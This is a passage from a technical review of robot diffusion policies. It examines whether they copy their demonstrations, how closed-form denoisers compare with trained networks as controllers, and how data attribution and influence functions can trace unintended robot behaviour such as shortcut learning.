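A diffusion policy that copies its demonstrations should rarely produce different actions for the same observation, because most observations occur only once in the data. The policies of Chew Chia and colleagues behaved almost this way when each observation had one recorded action.

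In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) investigated why policies that generate actions by flow matching do better than regression policies, which predict a single action directly. One popular explanation is that regression averages conflicting demonstrations, so they looked for evidence that standard robot tasks offer a choice of actions. They compared both types of policy on 28 benchmarks with the same network architectures, fixing the noise input at zero to turn a flow-matching network into a regression network. The flow-matching policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which require high precision.

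They then chose states where several actions seemed possible, such as the symmetry axis of the block in Push-T, and sampled many actions from each trained policy. The actions always formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went around the same side of the block. The Push-T policy had not learned a choice between left and right, although a diffusion policy can represent one.

A second test replaced the policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If half the samples went left and half went right, the averaged action would send the robot into the block, and the success rate would fall sharply. The table shows the success rates.

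| Task | Start from zero noise | Start from random noise | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (several household subtasks) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang (assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Averaging performed only two to four percentage points worse than random sampling, so most of the states the policies visited probably had no widely separated alternatives. Testing a few hand-picked states could not have established this.

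In a third test, Pan and colleagues recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations with a trained policy that always started from zero noise, so that the same observation always led to the same action. The flow-matching policy still scored higher, 0.72 to 0.64, but its lead was smaller than with the human demonstrations (0.78 to 0.58). Conflicting demonstrations may therefore explain part of its advantage, but not all of it.

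Both a policy that copies its demonstrations and a policy that has learned one sensible action for each situation would produce a single cluster and a harmless average. These tests do not measure the distance to recorded actions, so they can't distinguish the two policies.

### How sharply the action changes with the observation

A policy that always responds to the same observation with the same action can still behave in varied ways. In the Kitchen task, the demonstrators completed the subtasks in different orders. Pan and colleagues ran each type of policy 1,000 times with matching random seeds and found that all of them produced a similar variety of orders, including the regression policy, which is deterministic. Small differences in what the robot observed were enough to send it to a different subtask.

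A policy that switches like this must change its action sharply over a small change in the observation. Mathematicians measure this sharpness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. One might expect flow matching to allow sharper switches because it applies the network many times. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this. If the actions at each observation form a single peak (more precisely, if their distribution is $\kappa$-log-concave) and the exact velocity changes at a rate of at most $L$ with the observation, then the generated action satisfies

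$$\lVert\nabla_o \pi(z, o)\rVert \le L\sqrt{1 + \kappa^{-1}},$$

where $z$ is the random start. For a Gaussian distribution of actions, $1/\kappa$ is the variance. With a variance of 1 the limit is $1.41L$, and with no variance it is $L$. Even infinitely many denoising steps therefore cannot make the policy much steeper than the velocity.

To test this on trained policies, the researchers started from recorded states, disturbed the robot's action slightly so that the robot reached a nearby state, and measured how much the policy's next action changed. They averaged this change over 100 states.

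| Policy | Push-T, coordinates | Push-T, images | Kitchen | Tool-Hang, coordinates | Tool-Hang, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.90 | 0.55 | 14.07 | 1.71 | 1.65 |
| Flow matching | 0.45 | 0.20 | 12.43 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

The flow-matching policies changed their actions less sharply on every task. This is still compatible with copying from a lookup table. A lookup table's output jumps when the most similar recording changes but is constant between jumps, and measurements that start from recorded states would mostly fall in the constant parts. A more direct test would follow the policy's action along a path between two recorded observations and check whether it changes in steps.

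### Staying close to plausible actions

A perfectly trained regression policy would return the same recorded actions at recorded observations as a flow matching policy, so copying those actions cannot explain why flow matching does better on precise tasks. Pan and colleagues found that both types of policy predicted held-out expert actions about equally well. The difference appeared when they disturbed the robot so that it left the demonstrated states.

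At each disturbed state, Pan and colleagues collected the expert actions from neighbouring states and measured how much of the policy's action lay outside the span of those actions. This part was smaller for flow matching than for regression. They call this closeness to the expert actions manifold adherence, where the manifold is the thin region of plausible actions within the space of all possible actions. In an illustration from Push-T, plans generated with few denoising steps ran into the block, while those generated with more denoising steps went round it.

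An exact copy of a neighbouring action would pass this test perfectly, but so would any blend of the neighbours, including a harmful average of moving left and moving right. The test therefore supports only the claim that the policy's errors stay within familiar patterns of movement, which is weaker than the lookup account. That claim agrees with the cup experiment, where the diffusion policy stayed close to recorded movements in strange scenes and ACT did not.

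A much simpler policy has the same property. Pan and colleagues trained a network to predict the action in two steps, first from the observation alone and then from the observation and a slightly noisy version of the correct action. When the robot runs, the second step refines the first step's output, with no randomness. This policy performed almost as well as flow matching, although it does not learn a distribution of actions. Versions with only the noise or only the second step did no better than regression. Pan and colleagues do not know why the combination keeps actions plausible.

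### From agreement to copying during training

Policies also move closer to their training data as training continues. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, showed this with a simulated task in which a robot arm inserts a needle through a small hole. They divided 1,000 demonstrations into two training sets of 200 and a held-out set of 600, then trained a separate diffusion policy on each training set. At regular intervals, both policies generated an action chunk from the same held-out observation and the same starting noise. The researchers measured the difference

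$$D_{\text{split}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar a^{(1)}(o,z) - \bar a^{(2)}(o,z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar a^{(1)}$ and $\bar a^{(2)}$ are the two policies' chunks.

The difference between the two policies shrank at first and then grew. The policies first learned what their training sets had in common, and later each fitted its own set more closely. Favero and colleagues saw the same sequence in image networks trained on separate sets of faces. A growing difference could also mean that training had become unstable, so Sun and colleagues also measured how close each policy's actions were to its own training set. They took the average distance from the policy's actions to the nearest training action and divided it by the same average for held-out expert actions. A ratio of 1 means the policy's actions are as close to the training set as the held-out expert actions are. The ratio fell for both policies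 as training went on.

This ratio corrects for a weakness of the cup experiment's score. Where demonstrations are dense, even a perfect imitator produces actions close to some recording, but so does the expert in the held-out data. A falling ratio shows that the policy's actions are getting closer to its training data, but not that it ever copies them exactly.

The training loss continued to fall at every noise level, but the loss on held-out demonstrations rose at low noise. The rise was larger, and began at higher noise, for observations with few similar ones in the training set. The linear expert shows why low noise is so sensitive. If $s$ is the standard deviation of that expert's actions, a policy that copies the recorded ones has a squared error on new actions that is

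$$\frac{2s^2}{s^2\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)} = 2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

times that of the population optimum. With $s = 0.1$, this is 2.2 times at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 10 times at $\sigma = 0.05$. At low noise the noisy action is already a good estimate of the clean one, and a policy that ignores it in favour of a recording makes an unnecessary error. An auditor can therefore look for copying in the held-out loss at low noise without choosing a bandwidth or computing an exact denoiser.

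### Coverage and success rate

Copying affects the average success rate less than it affects the number of situations a policy can handle at all. Sun and colleagues measured both by running a policy $k$ times from the same starting condition and counting the condition as solved if at least one run succeeded. If $q(c)$ is the chance of success in one run from condition $c$, the expected share of solved conditions is

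$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_c\left[1 - (1 - q(c))^k\right].$$

For $k = 1$, this is the ordinary success rate. For large $k$, it measures coverage, the share of conditions from which the policy can succeed with enough attempts.

Suppose there are two starting conditions, and early in training a policy succeeds half the time from each. Its success rate is 50%, and it almost always succeeds at least once in ten attempts from either condition. After more training, it always succeeds from one condition and succeeds 10% of the time from the other. Its success rate has risen to 55%, but its average chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts has fallen to 83%.

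In the experiments on simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, coverage also peaked before the success rate, then often declined while the success rate kept rising or levelled off. The policies became more reliable from starting conditions they could already handle and lost their occasional successes from harder ones. For one held-out observation, 64 actions drawn from the policy after 800 passes through the data lay closer together than 64 drawn after 50 passes, but the best of the later actions was further from what the expert did than the best of the earlier ones.

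On a real robot, longer training reduced both the success rate and the share of starting states the policy could solve. Sun and colleagues trained a policy on 680 human demonstrations of a difficult version of Push-T and tested it after 46 and 200 passes through the data, with five runs from each of 20 starting states. After 46 passes, the policy had a success rate 10% higher and solved 20% more of the starting states within five attempts than it did after 200. With only 20 starting states, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

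The loss of coverage also matters for further training. In two simulated tasks, the researchers collected the same number of runs from an earlier and a later version of the policy that had similar success rates, added the successful runs to the demonstrations, and trained new policies. On the needle task, the new policy succeeded 37% of the time when the added runs came from the earlier version and 32% when they came from the later one. Within 32 attempts, the new policies solved 89% and 81% of the starting conditions, respectively. The later version's successes were less useful as training data because they came from fewer starting conditions.

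He et al. concluded that a policy needs to overfit. They held out a third of their demonstrations and found that the loss on those demonstrations was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy could not yet accurately reproduce even its training movements. But this may only show that held-out loss is a poor guide to when training should stop. The result may also be specific to very small datasets, since the image experiments of Bonnaire et al. suggest that models trained on such datasets never produce good output before they start copying their training data.

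Two experiments suggest that robots can perform well without so much overfitting. Sun and colleagues trained a second generative model to produce new pairs of observations and actions, and discarded later versions of it that had moved too close to the training data. Policies trained on equal amounts of real and generated data kept their coverage late in training, and their success rates matched or exceeded those of ordinary policies. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed overfitting in standard diffusion policies trained on 140 demonstrations of Push-T. They added a penalty that keeps the network's weights close to their initial distribution, which raised success rates on several tasks, with the largest gains when data were scarce.

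### The datasets on which policies copy

The evidence for copying is strongest when there are only a few dozen demonstrations, spaced far apart, with one movement for each situation. The cup policy, trained in that setting, chose a recorded movement even halfway between training positions. With about 200 demonstrations per task, the evidence supports a gradual movement towards the training data, and the high similarity scores are harder to interpret because the demonstrations are closer together. In two-dimensional toy experiments, He and colleagues found that networks filled in short gaps between training points and copied individual points where the gaps were larger. The density of demonstrations around a situation may therefore matter more than their total number, as the held-out losses of Sun and colleagues also suggest.

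The dataset size at which a robot policy stops copying is unknown. In the artificial task of Chew Chia and colleagues, copying nearly disappeared with 100,000 observations that each had one action. A few hundred robot demonstrations can contain that many observations, but neighbouring windows overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent examples.

None of these experiments compared a trained policy's denoiser with the exact denoiser $D^*$ on the same noisy actions. Two policies can generate the same movement even when their denoisers disagree at high noise, and small disagreements between denoisers can lead to different movements. Sun and colleagues came closest by taking measurements at separate noise levels, but they compared predictions with recorded actions instead of with $D^*$.

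Indirect evidence suggests that a direct comparison would find behavior other than copying or generalization. In *Is Your Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models that take an extra input, such as text or a robot's observation. They found that these models consistently depart from ideal denoising, and that common samplers therefore produce different outputs. With exact denoisers for a single distribution and small enough steps, samplers with and without fresh noise would produce the same distribution. If their distributions clearly differ, the network matches neither the empirical optimum nor the population optimum at every noise level. An auditor could run this check without demonstrations.

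### Large pretrained policies

Researchers know much less about copying in large policies that learn from many tasks. GR00T's scores in the cup experiment measure closeness to the 30 cup demonstrations, not to the much larger collection of movements in its earlier training. A movement that looks like a blend of two cup demonstrations could be close to a recording from that collection. Checking this would require searching the whole collection, which outsiders often cannot obtain.

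Sun and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor of π0, on 65 simulated household tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Coverage again peaked before the success rate did, then declined. Further training on particular tasks also worked better when it started from an earlier version of the model with more coverage. These results resemble those from the smaller policies, but the clearest evidence of fitting to particular demonstrations came from the experiment with separate training sets, which used only a small policy on one task.

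Pan and colleagues trained π0 further on 130 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. On the benchmark's long tasks, the flow-matching policy succeeded 81.6% of the time, the two-step policy 82.2% and the regression policy 78.0%. So learning a distribution of actions seems to matter little in a large model too, at least for success on this benchmark. We can't tell from these success rates whether the model copied its demonstrations.

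Fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring copying back. According to the blog of Label Studio, a data-labelling program, researchers analysed the internal features of vision-language-action models fine-tuned on small datasets and found that most corresponded to memorized training sequences. Gu and colleagues also found copying after fine-tuning a pretrained image model on a few hundred pictures. An auditor of a large policy should therefore first compare the policy's movements with the fine-tuning demonstrations, which it is most likely to have copied and which are few enough to search completely.

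## Closed-form policies as stand-ins for trained ones

The exact formula can also control a robot without any trained network. In June 2026, Mishra and Manchester built such a controller, the closed-form diffusion policy, and tested it on tasks from earlier work on trained diffusion policies. If both kinds of policy fail in the same situations, an auditor could use the formula to find where a trained policy is likely to fail.

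### From an observation to an action

The program first cuts the demonstrations into windows, each with two consecutive observations and a chunk of 12 steps for Push-T or 24 for the other tasks. Whenever the robot needs a new chunk, the program does the following:

1. It finds the windows whose observations are nearest to the current one in ordinary distance (2,000 windows for Push-T, 350 for the other tasks).
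2. It measures the distances again in units of the local spread, using the covariance $\Sigma$ of these observations: $\sqrt{(o-o_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(o-o_i)}$. This is the Mahalanobis distance.
3. It draws a chunk of Gaussian noise and denoises it in 100 rounds, using the conditional formula for finite demonstrations.
4. It sends the resulting actions to the robot, then starts again with a new observation.

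The noise scheme mixes action and noise as $a_s = (1-s)A + sz$, and each round lowers $s$ by 0.01. If $k$ rounds remain, the update works out as

$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{1}{k}\left(a - D(a,o)\right).$$

The first round moves the chunk 1% of the way towards the denoiser's output $D$, and the last round moves it all the way. The final action is therefore the last weighted average of stored chunks.

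To keep that average from reducing to a single recording, the program uses the smoothing from *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, with random shifts of standard deviation $\tau$. Suppose the noise is nearly gone and the chunk sits on one recording. If another recording is $2\tau$ away, about 16% of the shifts land closer to it, so the output blends the two. If it is $6\tau$ away, only about 0.1% of the shifts do. A small $\tau$ can therefore blend near-duplicates without averaging left and right.

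### Benchmark results

The table compares the closed-form policy with the two trained diffusion policies of Chi and colleagues. The Push-T score is the share of the target area that the block covers, and the other scores are success rates. All policies received object positions instead of camera images.

| Task | Closed-form policy | Trained convolutional network | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
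| Push-T | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Lift (pick up a cube) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Can (move a can to a bin) | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Square (place a square nut on a peg) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Transport (two arms hand over an object) | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

Mishra and Manchester also tested a policy that replays the chunk from the nearest window, using the same Mahalanobis distance. It scored 0.63 on Push-T, but only 0.14 on Square, 0.07 on Tool-Hang, 0.02 on Can and 0.01 on Transport. Averaging over neighbours therefore makes a large difference, even with the same recordings and distance.

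Each trained policy's score is an average over the network's last ten saved versions, which makes the comparison with the formula fairer than using the best version would. On Tool-Hang, for example, the convolutional network's best version scored 0.50. Mishra and Manchester also ran 150 episodes for each task other than Push-T, while a bug limited Chi and colleagues to 22 starting states on those tasks. Researchers still use the 2023 figures as a baseline, for example in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), which also used 22 runs per evaluation.

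On a real robot, the closed-form policy moved the T-shaped block to its target in 18 of 25 episodes (72%), so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 88%. The policy used only simulated demonstrations, and on the robot it faced noisy position estimates and friction that differed from the simulation's. Some failures occurred because the policy tried to push against a wall that existed only in the simulation. Mishra and Manchester give no success rate for a trained policy on the same robot, where the network ran too slowly on the laptop processor for smooth motion.

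The closed-form policy takes half a second to prepare, compared with hours of training for the network, but that half second excludes the time spent tuning the bandwidth for each task. The trained policies do not need this tuning.

### Why the formula fails on Can

The gap on Can is far too large to be due to chance. Mishra and Manchester suggest that it may arise because the can's starting position varies much more than the objects' positions in other tasks. This spreads the 200 demonstrations further apart, so the can is usually some distance from any recorded position. They did not test this explanation, for example by restricting the starting positions or adding demonstrations.

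The explanation is plausible because the actions in these tasks are absolute positions. A policy that replays a grasp recorded when the can was 2 cm further left will close the gripper 2 cm too far left. The trained networks must have learned to adjust the grasp to the can's position.

That adjustment may be small. In He and colleagues' simulated can task, a trained policy's movements averaged only 2 mm from the nearest demonstration, close enough that they called it copying. A residual of a few millimetres could look negligible in an audit even if it is why the policy works.

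### Do both kinds of policy fail in the same places?

Mishra and Manchester propose using the formula to identify difficult tasks and regions with too little data, and to study how the data affect a policy. They give two main reasons to expect the formula to behave like a trained diffusion policy.

Six average scores can't show that the formula resembles diffusion policies in particular, even if the same tasks are difficult for both, because some tasks are hard for most policies. Across the six tasks in the table, the formula's scores have a correlation of 0.66 with those of the convolutional network, but this falls to 0.17 without Tool-Hang. With all six tasks included, the correlation is about zero for the transformer and 0.47 for LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network that does not use diffusion.

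The other reason is that both kinds of policy share a failure. On Push-T, both sometimes looped when the block was in the top left quarter of the workspace. Loops occur where demonstrations are sparse. The robot carries out a chunk of actions, but its new observation is still closest to the same recording, so the policy outputs nearly the same chunk again. Longer chunks help because the robot ends up further from where it started. A larger bandwidth also helps but makes the actions less precise.

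This similarity is more specific than the correlation between scores, and it has a plausible mechanism. But while Mishra and Manchester saw more loops with the formula, they do not report how often each policy looped or whether both looped from the same starting states. To measure the overlap, one could run both policies from the same several hundred starting states and count the states from which both loop. If each policy looped from 10% of the states independently, both would loop from about 1%, so a much higher figure would support using the formula to predict a network's failures.

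Similar success rates are weak evidence of similar denoisers. On Push-T, the formula and the transformer get almost the same score, but on Tool-Hang the transformer succeeds more than four times as often. A policy can also do well on Push-T without a denoiser. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) describes a policy that moves towards the recorded trajectories and then along them. This policy earned a higher reward on Push-T than diffusion policies did.

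A closer comparison would at least give both methods the same notion of similarity. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) does this for large robot models. It uses a model's own visual features to look up recorded actions and compares them with the output of the model's learned policy. Any remaining difference comes from how the two methods turn the features into actions.

### Adding the formula to a trained network

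Mishra and Manchester also combined closed-form and trained denoisers in the same denoising process. They wanted a trained Push-T policy to move clockwise around the head of the block. They therefore built one closed-form denoiser, $D_{\text{all}}$, from all the demonstrations, and another, $D_{\text{clock}}$, from a version without the counter-clockwise movements. In terms of denoisers, they replaced the trained prediction $D_\theta$ with

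$$D_\theta + w\,(D_{\text{clock}} - D_{\text{all}}),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the change. The edited policy moved clockwise as intended and scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the original policy and 0.79 for the formula built from the clockwise data alone.

Another experiment used a network trained only on Push-T data with the block on the left side, and used the formula for the data from the right side. The two scored 0.36 and 0.33 separately and 0.58 together, because the formula covered the cases where the network had no data.

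Both experiments show that closed-form predictions are useful to a trained network, but neither shows that the two agree. In the clockwise experiment, any error that $D_{\text{clock}}$ and $D_{\text{all}}$ share cancels out, and the researchers switched the guidance off for the last few rounds. They evaluated both functions on the same noisy actions, as an audit would, but reported the combined policy's performance, not the difference between the predictions.

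### The control problem that the formula solves

In November 2026, Jia and colleagues published an analysis of what the formula does wrong as a controller. They compare it with behavioural control, a family of engineering methods that also combines recorded trajectories. A behavioural controller takes the machine's recent history (its latest observations and actions) and searches for weights $g_i$, summing to one, that combine the recorded histories into the current one. It then applies the same weights to the actions that followed those recorded histories. If the machine is linear and the data are varied enough, such combinations can reproduce every possible trajectory.

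Let $o$ now stand for the whole recent history. Jia and colleagues prove that the closed-form policy's weights are the only solution of the following problem:

$$\min_{g_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i g_i = 1}\ \sum_i g_i\left(\frac{\lVert o_i - o\rVert^2}{2h^2} + \frac{\lVert A_i - a\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \sum_i g_i\log(N g_i).$$

They call this behavioural denoising. The term in large brackets penalizes weight on windows whose history or action is far from the current one, and the logarithmic term penalizes uneven weights. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one window to another must not change the total. This requires $\log g_i$ to equal a constant minus the bracketed term, which gives the softmax weights of the closed-form policy.

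The penalty on histories has two parts. Writing $\bar o = \sum_i g_i o_i$ for the combined history,

$$\sum_i g_i\lVert o_i - o\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar o - o\rVert^2 + \sum_i g_i\lVert o_i - \bar o\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the distance between the combined history and the current one, and the second is the spread of the histories in the combination. Behavioural control penalizes only the distance, so it may combine recordings from anywhere in the data. The closed-form policy penalizes both, so it uses nearby recordings but does not reproduce the current history.

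The earlier example with two demonstrations shows the effect. The demonstrator chose $-1$ at $o = 0$ and $+1$ at $o = 1$, and the robot is at 0.4. With $h = 0.3$ and very high noise, the formula gives the demonstrations weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average history is then 0.25 instead of 0.4, and the weighted average action is $-0.50$. If the expert's action changes in a straight line between the two observations, the right action is $-0.20$. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give both the right history and the right action.

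The formula also cannot extrapolate, because its weights are never negative. At $o = 1.2$, the same straight line gives an action of 1.4, which would require weights of $-0.2$ on $-1$ and $1.2$ on $+1$. With nonnegative weights, the average of $-1$ and $+1$ cannot exceed 1.

### A bound on the error

Jia and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a combination of recorded actions can be from what the expert would do. Let $\kappa(o)$ be a smooth rule that describes the expert. The constant $L$ limits how fast the expert's action changes with the history, and $B$ limits how fast that rate of change itself varies. Each recorded action may differ from the rule by some deviation $\eta_i$. Then

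$$\Big\lVert \sum_i g_i A_i - \kappa(o)\Big\rVert \ \le\ \underbrace{L\,\lVert o - \bar o\rVert}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{\frac{B}{2}\sum_i |g_i|\,\lVert o_i - \bar o\rVert^2}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{\Big\lVert\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i\Big\rVert}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The mismatch term arises because the combined action suits the history $\bar o$ instead of the current one. The curvature term arises because averaging is exact only if the expert's rule is linear over the region covered. The noise term is what remains of the demonstrators' individual deviations.

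When the closed-form policy ends at a single recording, that recording has all the weight and the curvature term is zero. The error can then be as large as $L$ times the distance to the recorded history, plus that recording's entire deviation. In the Can example, $L$ is about 1 because the gripper must move as far as the can, so a distance of 2 cm gives an error of 2 cm.

Averaging $n$ recordings with equal weights divides the mean squared noise by $n$ if their deviations from a rule $\kappa$ are independent. If some demonstrators went left and others right, and $\kappa$ describes one route, then every recording of the other route deviates from $\kappa$ in the same direction, so averaging does not help.

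An earlier paper, *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar bound and builds another policy that combines recordings without training a network. It points out that adding more neighbours to an ordinary average may not remove the mismatch, while negative weights can. But large positive and negative weights increase the curvature term, so extrapolation is safe only over short distances. The policy also corrects the combined action with a simple regression, and it performed about as well as trained policies such as π0.5, in some cases better.

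### Correcting the formula

The correction of Jia and colleagues fits a straight line to the nearby recordings and follows it from the combined history to the current one:

$$u = \bar A + \alpha K\,(o - \bar o).$$

Here $\bar A$ is the weighted average of the recorded actions, $K$ is the slope of the line, and $\alpha$ is 1 near the data and smaller farther away, which limits extrapolation. In the two-demonstration example, the slope is 2, so the correction changes the action from $-0.50$ to $-0.20$.

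The method first draws one action from the closed-form policy, because a line fitted through both left-going and right-going recordings would be useless. It fits the line around that action and gives little weight to recordings far from the line. It keeps the line from one time step to the next unless too few recordings support it.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In the first three, the expert was an optimizing controller whose commands included random noise. The table shows successful trials. Select-DPC was the strongest of the earlier behavioural control methods.

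| Task | Closed-form policy | Corrected method | Select-DPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Land a rocket | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reach five targets with a two-joint arm | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Push-T | not tested | 19 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The closed-form policy swung the pole up but could not keep it upright, and it made the rocket overshoot or undershoot the landing pad. A simpler version of the correction, which did not commit to one way of acting or limit extrapolation, succeeded in 10, 10 and 4 trials on the first three tasks. Most of the improvement on the pole and rocket tasks therefore came from correcting the mismatch. In its three failures with the arm, the full method reached every target but exceeded a height limit by about 1 cm or less.

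Another version had to reproduce the current history exactly as a weighted average of recorded histories, with no negative weights. It never returned an action, because no such average could match the starting history. So even an ordinary start can require some extrapolation.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the closed-form policy, because Jia and colleagues left out the smoothing that Mishra and Manchester use. Jia and colleagues also did not test a trained diffusion policy on any of the tasks, so their experiments show the formula's weaknesses as a controller but not whether a trained network corrects them.

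It is unclear whether the correction helps on Push-T. The corrected method had a mean score of 0.66, lower than the closed-form policy's 0.80, but the two groups of trials used different starting states and settings. The success rate was 38%, despite a median score of 0.98, because a trial succeeded only if the block covered more than 95% of the target. The local line may suit balancing better than pushing, because the right action can change abruptly when the fingertip touches the block.

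### Which departures would be improvements

A trained policy that corrected these weaknesses would differ from the closed-form policy and control the robot better. The clearest case is a policy that adjusts to the current observation. At very high noise, the formula returns the weighted average $\bar A$, which is $-0.50$ in the example with two demonstrations. If the expert follows the straight line, a perfect network returns $-0.20$, so its residual is $+0.30$. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the formula returns almost exactly $-1$, and the same network's residual is $+0.80$.

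An auditor could check for this by computing the correction $K(o - \bar o)$ from the demonstrations and comparing it with the residual at high noise. If the two agree in size and direction, the network is probably adjusting its action as the nearby demonstrations suggest. The check makes sense only if those demonstrations show one way of acting. If the expert actually switches from left to right at $o = 0.5$, the same straight line gives 0 there, an action that sends the robot into the block.

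A network also improves by ignoring the noise in a recording. In the linear example, a network that returned the expert's mean action at high noise levels would have a residual of $-0.15$ against the single recording.

Just outside the recorded range, a network may have to produce an action larger than any in the nearby demonstrations, as the pole and rocket tasks suggest. Further out, the demonstrations give little information about the right action, and the bound becomes too loose to distinguish good extrapolation from bad. Leaving a loop is also a useful departure from the formula if the new action makes progress on the task. The auditor has to run the policy to check this, because the residual shows only that the network's action differs from the formula's.

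## What a gap from the exact denoiser says about unintended behaviour

Unintended behaviour in a policy can come from the demonstrations, the way the network generalizes, a misleading cue in the observations, or a later change to the network. The size of the gap between the network and the exact denoiser differs between these cases, and in some it is close to zero even though the policy does something its designers did not want.

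No published study appears to have used an exact denoiser to look for unintended behaviour in robot policies or image generators. The case for such an audit therefore rests on the mathematics and experiments with related methods.

### Behaviour copied from the demonstrations

Wei and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations that used the wrong bins, and the policy learned to use them too. The exact denoiser for those demonstrations leads to the same bins, so a well-trained network would have a residual close to zero, and an auditor who relied on the residual alone would approve the policy.

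The formula is still useful here, because its weights show which demonstrations an action came from. If the robot heads for the wrong bin and one demonstration has a weight of 0.9, the auditor can watch that recording. Tracing an output to the training examples behind it is called data attribution.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du et al., 2025) uses such weights to attribute generated images to training images. The method adds noise to a generated image, compares each of its patches with patches from every training image, and weights the training patches by Kamb and Ganguli's shift-equivariant formula. A training image scores highly if its patches get large weights at many positions and noise levels.

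To test the scores, they trained networks on 64 random halves of the training set, three networks per half, and checked whether the scores predicted each half's loss on a given image. For images generated from a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.16. The best earlier method that does not need the network reached 0.05, and the best method that uses the network's gradients reached 0.19. These correlations are all weak, so an auditor should treat the top-ranked examples as candidates to inspect, not proven causes.

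The method doesn't use the network, so its result is the same for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues found that the scores worked across several architectures and argue that they reflect something all the models share. But if two policies learn from the same demonstrations and only one behaves badly, the method's weights cannot explain the difference.

Influence functions can, because they measure a training example's effect through the network itself. As *TUCO* (2026) explains, they estimate how some quantity $f$ would change if one example $z$ counted slightly more in training:

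$$\Psi(\hat z, z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat z;\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss on $z$, and $\hat z$ is the case under investigation. The last factor describes how the example affects the network's weights $\theta$, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives corrects for the curvature of the total loss, and the first factor describes how $f$ changes with the weights. Retraining the network without each example would measure the effect more directly but would require much more computation.

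Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extended this from single predictions to whole robot runs. They run the policy $m$ times and give each run $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

$$\hat\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tau}\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big),$$

where $T$ is the length of a run and $\Psi$ now measures how much a recorded step $(s,a)$ raised the probability of the action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative score.

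In one experiment, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. When the researchers tested the policy against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. The researchers used the scores to identify the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and rebalanced the data accordingly. A policy newly trained on the rebalanced data succeeded in 84% of its runs.

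The closed-form weights take much less work to obtain than the method of Agia and colleagues, which needed 25 runs on the real robot or 100 in simulation, access to the network's gradients, and about as much computing as training the policy. But that method's success labels contain information about what the designer wanted, which the exact denoiser lacks. The closed-form weights also describe the formula, so they credibly explain the network's action only where the residual is small.

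### Behaviour that comes from generalization

A network that generalizes has a large residual whether the result is good or bad. In the earlier example with two demonstrations, a network that returned $-0.2$ at $o = 0.4$ had a residual of $+0.8$ against the formula with a bandwidth of 0.1.

That output is right if the expert's action changes linearly and wrong if the expert switches abruptly from left to right, but the residual is the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs another source of information, such as held-out demonstrations near $o = 0.4$ or a person who knows the task.

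### Behaviour that follows a misleading cue

A policy can also learn to respond to the wrong part of the observation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic example of a driving policy that sees both the road and the dashboard. The brake indicator is on whenever the driver has begun to brake, so the policy may learn to brake in response to the light rather than to a hazard ahead. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) credits de Haan and colleagues with identifying this problem, called causal confusion, in 2019.

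The demonstrations may be consistent with the wrong rule. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot can find the cup directly or work out its position from the bowl, and a linear policy can mix the two in infinitely many ways that fit the data equally well.

Researchers also call this shortcut learning, and there is now plenty of evidence for it in robot policies. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on two sets of real demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint and instruction. When they gave the policy the instruction from one set and the viewpoint from the other, it often carried out the task that went with the viewpoint, and its success rate was only 20%. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut disappeared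 and the success rate rose to 75%. In simulation, a diffusion policy trained from scratch also relied on the viewpoint.

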